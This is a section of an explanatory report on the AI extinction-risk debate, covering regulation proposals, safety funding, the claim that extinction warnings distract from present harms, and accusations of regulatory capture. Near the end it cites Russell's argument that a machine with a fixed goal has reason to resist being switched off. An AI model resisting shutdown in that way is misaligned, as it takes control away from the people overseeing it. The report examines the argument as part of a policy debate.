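On November 30, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

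Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. For example, a company could train a model by trial and error on difficult programming tasks. The model might become far more capable without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so it would stay within the limit. Computation, the measure used in the pause letter, has a similar weakness, so any agreement of this kind would first need research on better measures.

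### Does a demand for regulation still bring in research money?

Governments asked to restrict AI often offer to fund research instead. The pause letter asked for a moratorium and new regulators. Sunak accepted that the danger might be real, but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He offered an institute to study it instead. Supporters of the letter got research, one of their smaller requests, but neither the moratorium nor the new regulators.

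A government may also pay for safety research without accepting the warning. AI Forge, a joint program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its second round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The program closely resembles one that the White House proposed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, three months before the call for a ban. That plan was hostile to heavy regulation. It argued that the military and others can't rely on AI in matters of life and death if nobody understands how it works, and it never mentioned extinction as a reason for the research.

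Accidents may now lead to more public funding than statements do. In October 2026 Britain promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, equal to half its existing four-year budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects growing concern about AI with security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The government itself argued that the country would get AI's economic benefits only if it could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents safety alongside support for British AI firms, much as ministers did in April 2023.

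About two-thirds of the £621 million itemized in the UK plan is for security programs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). These include a new laboratory to defend against biological threats. The government will give it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in resources. This is a lot of money for safety in a broad sense, but little of the laboratory's work is likely to show how to align a superhuman machine.

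The newer demands would require research if governments took them seriously. An international slowdown needs ways to check that nobody is secretly training a larger model, and scientists can't reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe without studying how to make it so. But a campaign for a ban also competes with research for staff and donations. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them academic research. Its 2025 grants totaled about the same, but included $1 million for the media company HITRECORD. By November 2026 it had paused its fellowship for doctoral students, and its only open program was for people who make online content about the dangers of AI.

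## Did the warnings crowd out other concerns or serve AI companies?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about AI's present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, and nobody has shown that AI safety grants took money from other AI research. The charge that warnings serve AI companies is harder to dismiss, because the heads of those companies now ask for rules that their firms could easily afford. But many people who play down the danger also have money at stake, and we can't tell whether a warning is true from the speaker's interests.

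### Ghost stories

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called his warnings a distraction. She told Fast Company that the real problem is the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*). Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* quotes her remark that "ghost stories are contagious". According to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023), she thought people were neglecting harms including bias, disinformation and software that scans private phones.

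Hinton had given such critics some reason to be annoyed. Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalized groups. Hinton later told CNN that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter of March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They listed harms that they said the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", which make software sound like an independent actor when its builders are responsible for what it does. If a bank's software unfairly turns down Black applicants, for example, asking what "the AI" was thinking shifts blame away from the bank. That is a good reason to choose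 words carefully, but people can worry about future machines without excusing the companies that build them.

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that effective altruism's money was driving the AI research agenda and, ironically, creating a race to build harmful systems.

Some established institutions also complained about the attention given to these warnings. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The UK House of Lords thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

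### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber, who studies how people think about climate change, proposed that everyone has a "finite pool of worry" to divide among their concerns. If so, more worry about one danger leaves less for the others.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça apply this idea to superhuman AI. They borrow the word "charismatic" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it to describe leaders with unusual personal appeal, and extend it to dangers that make gripping stories. Their main example is Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Climate change has no such villain, and they conclude that people may worry too much about Skynet and too little about the climate.

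Even if people have a fixed amount of worry, warnings about extinction needn't take much of it away from AI's present harms. Suppose a person has 100 points of worry, with 2 on extinction by AI, 3 on biased software, 20 on the climate and the rest elsewhere. A frightening article raises their worry about extinction from 2 points to 7, and the extra 5 come from the other concerns in proportion to their size. Biased software loses about 0.15 points and the climate loses about 1. The numbers are invented, but they show that the concern losing the most would probably be a large one unrelated to AI, which isn't what Whittaker and Gebru were complaining about.

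Worries can also reinforce each other, as the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues in its title. Someone who reads that companies can't fully control their most advanced models may also be less willing to trust those companies to sort job applications.

### What frightening headlines do

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction charge in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the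 style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and in the third the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. These ratings should have fallen if the distraction charge were right.

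One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false alarms on average, so they used a stricter standard. The drop narrowly failed to meet that standard, and there was no drop in the larger third experiment.

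Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is strong evidence against the simple charge that a scary headline makes readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants read five headlines once. For the main results, participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm ten out of ten. Editors, legislators and grant-makers have to prioritize some harms over others because their space, time and money are limited.

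### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, judged how optimistic it was and marked any specific hopes or fears.

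Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's first warning. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fears about jobs and ethics grew in the same years, and so did hopes for healthcare, so the fear of losing control didn't crowd out the other topics in the newspaper.

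The figures for this fear are rough. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, about eight a year, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When the researchers checked such marks for a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth were wrong. But they found a similar trend in Reddit posts.

In Britain, the sociologist Brigitte Nerlich found about 200 newspaper articles on AI and existential risk between 2007 and June 2023. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), she noticed Musk's name more often from 2015 onward, so famous speakers probably helped put the subject in the papers. Their effect is harder to isolate after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines which found that coverage increased and became more negative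 after the release, but by then people were also using the technology themselves.

### What the public thinks

Many people agree with the warning when polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard students a year later. But agreeing required no sacrifice and no choice between preventing extinction and addressing other problems.

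Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, present harms hold the public's attention better than extinction does, which is the opposite of what the critics claim.

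Their result is also relevant to an argument from August 2026, reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's very negative view of AI, which has added to opposition to new data centers. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Amodei had an obvious reason to say this, but if fears about jobs move people more than fears of extinction, warnings about extinction are unlikely to be the main reason the public dislikes AI.

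### Attention and budgets

Research on public opinion can't show where funding went. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or what regulators work on.

The Ford Foundation gave more money per year to two groups critical of AI's present harms after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. This is more than McAleese's estimate for all AI safety grants in 2024, though the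 foundations set no timetable for spending it.

These figures count against the idea that fear of extinction quickly cut off other funding. They don't show that the critics lost nothing, because the foundations may have planned the grants before the warnings and might have given even more without them.

Different funders would have spent the safety money on different things. Moskovitz's advisers compared AI with other ways of doing good, so they would more likely have recommended pandemic prevention or global health than audits of hiring software. Britain's taskforce did redirect money toward safety, but it came from planned infrastructure and public services. The American research program more plausibly displaced other research, because up to $15 million of its budget could have gone to other computer science.

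To show that AI safety took money from other research, someone would need the budgets of funders that pay for both, and evidence of what they would have funded instead. No study seems to have done this. Researchers' time is also limited, and a computer scientist who moves into AI safety has less time to study bias, even if both fields have plenty of money.

Critics have somewhat better evidence from political agendas. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned extinction or loss of control, or related subjects. The organizers said other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, so governments could evidently deal with both.

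### Are warnings advertisements?

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that speculation about extinction supports the tech industry's aspirations, and that institutes which study AI's dangers help spread this speculation. His language is heated, and he offers little evidence that any particular warning raised a company's sales or share price.

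For *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat read 31 prominent texts on AI, 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists" and the rest by critics or writers who presented several views. They concluded that the debate's economic assumptions support particular political interests, and that treating AI's future as nearly settled leaves voters less room to decide it. They chose the texts by hand, and close reading can show whom an argument helps but not why someone made it.

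Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are advertisements, since a good advertisement doesn't turn the public against the product. Both could be right if the warnings impress investors and frighten everyone else. But Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he can't have been advertising its products then. He may have been sincere and still found the warning useful later.

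### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulations to their own advantage, often to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He repeated the accusation in August 2026, and again when Amodei proposed new laws on November 30.

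His argument is about fixed costs, which don't depend on a company's size. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his view that large laboratories can absorb the cost of audits and tests, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of revenue at Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, and half of revenue at a start-up that brings in $40 million.

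People who want regulation share some of this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for opposing rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI thinks regulation "should never come from industry", just as a player shouldn't referee the match. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the biggest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

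Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Under such an exemption, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. But people can download some small models and strip out their safeguards, and an exemption may leave those models unregulated.

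Whether a rule leads to capture therefore depends on its details. A rule that required expensive tests from every company would protect the leaders, but a pause at a fixed level of ability would give their competitors time to catch up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would mainly have stopped OpenAI while some of the signatories' own companies improved their models.

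Kahn answered Sacks with the example of San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite strict food safety rules. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but diners are still better off with them. The comparison is useful but too comforting, because a new AI company, unlike a new restaurant, needs billions of dollars' worth of computers.

In September, Sacks also advised the companies to slow down if they believed their own warnings, without asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks is right that nothing prevents a worried company from stopping alone, and Anthropic did delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, and an agreement between rivals to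 hold back their products is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. Executives could therefore be expected to make the same request whether they were worried about AI or wanted a cartel.

### People with less to gain

The charge of self-interest is weak against people with nothing to sell. Turing and Good warned about intelligent machines decades before anyone could make money from them. Among those warning today, Russell is a professor, and Bengio founded a nonprofit.

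Hinton gave up a senior job at Google and told the *New York Times* that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how this might affect the company (Fortune, 2023). His sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because he was 75 and said he was leaving partly because of his age (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Whittaker suggested that Hinton still had investments in many AI start-ups. If so, they would give him at least as much reason to keep quiet about the danger as to exaggerate it.

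Academics have interests too. Gebru and her co-authors called academics enjoying the AI boom "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Safety researchers' grants depend on donors who fear superhuman AI, and researchers who study bias also depend on donors who share their concerns. If losing a job shows sincerity, Gebru's case is clearer than Hinton's, because Google fired her. Whittaker says Google forced her out, though the company says she chose to leave. People on both sides evidently believe what they say.

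### Investors, political money and Musk

The same suspicion should apply to optimists. Marc Andreessen, who called slowing AI down a form of murder, invests in AI companies through his firm and stands to lose money if governments restrict them. Baker is also an investor. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was hypocritical to accuse Anthropic of self-interest, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. It asked the same about Anthropic, which was raising and spending billions on the technology it said it feared.

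Opponents of strict rules have spent heavily on politics. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to promote AI before the 2026 midterms. The same article reports that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying, but lobbying is different from election spending, so the two figures don't show which side spent more overall. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all moving into political spending by April 2026.

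Anthropic's financial interests are also very large. It listed its shares in November at a value of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). A month earlier, Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company couldn't afford to let more competitors into the market unless its revenue kept accelerating.

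Musk has both warned about AI and helped start companies that build it. He helped found OpenAI after his 2014 warnings but left on bad terms in 2018. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He signed the institute's pause letter in March 2023 and within months announced his own AI company, xAI. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters.

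A pause would have helped a newcomer like xAI catch up, which is good reason to suspect Musk's motives for signing the letter. That suspicion doesn't easily apply to his 2014 warnings, which he made nine years before he had such a company to protect. It also doesn't apply to Bengio, who signed the same letter.

### What an interest can prove

A speaker's interest weakens their testimony, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. An independent expert would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the expert's warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 69%:

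(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

Now suppose the warning comes from an executive who gains from it and would give it 60% of the time even if the model were safe. The estimate then rises only from 20% to 27%. If the executive would give the same warning whatever the facts, the estimate stays at 20%, because the warning is not evidence either way. People who conclude that AI must be safe because Amodei profits from calling it dangerous are mistakenly treating his warning as evidence of safety.

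Listeners can check an argument for themselves, unlike testimony. Russell's claim that a machine with a fixed goal has reason to resist being switched off is just as sound or unsound if a chief executive makes it instead of a professor. Sacks's investments likewise don't affect whether his claim about fixed costs is true. Legislators can test it by reading the bill, working out what a company with ten employees would pay, and finding out who chooses the auditors.
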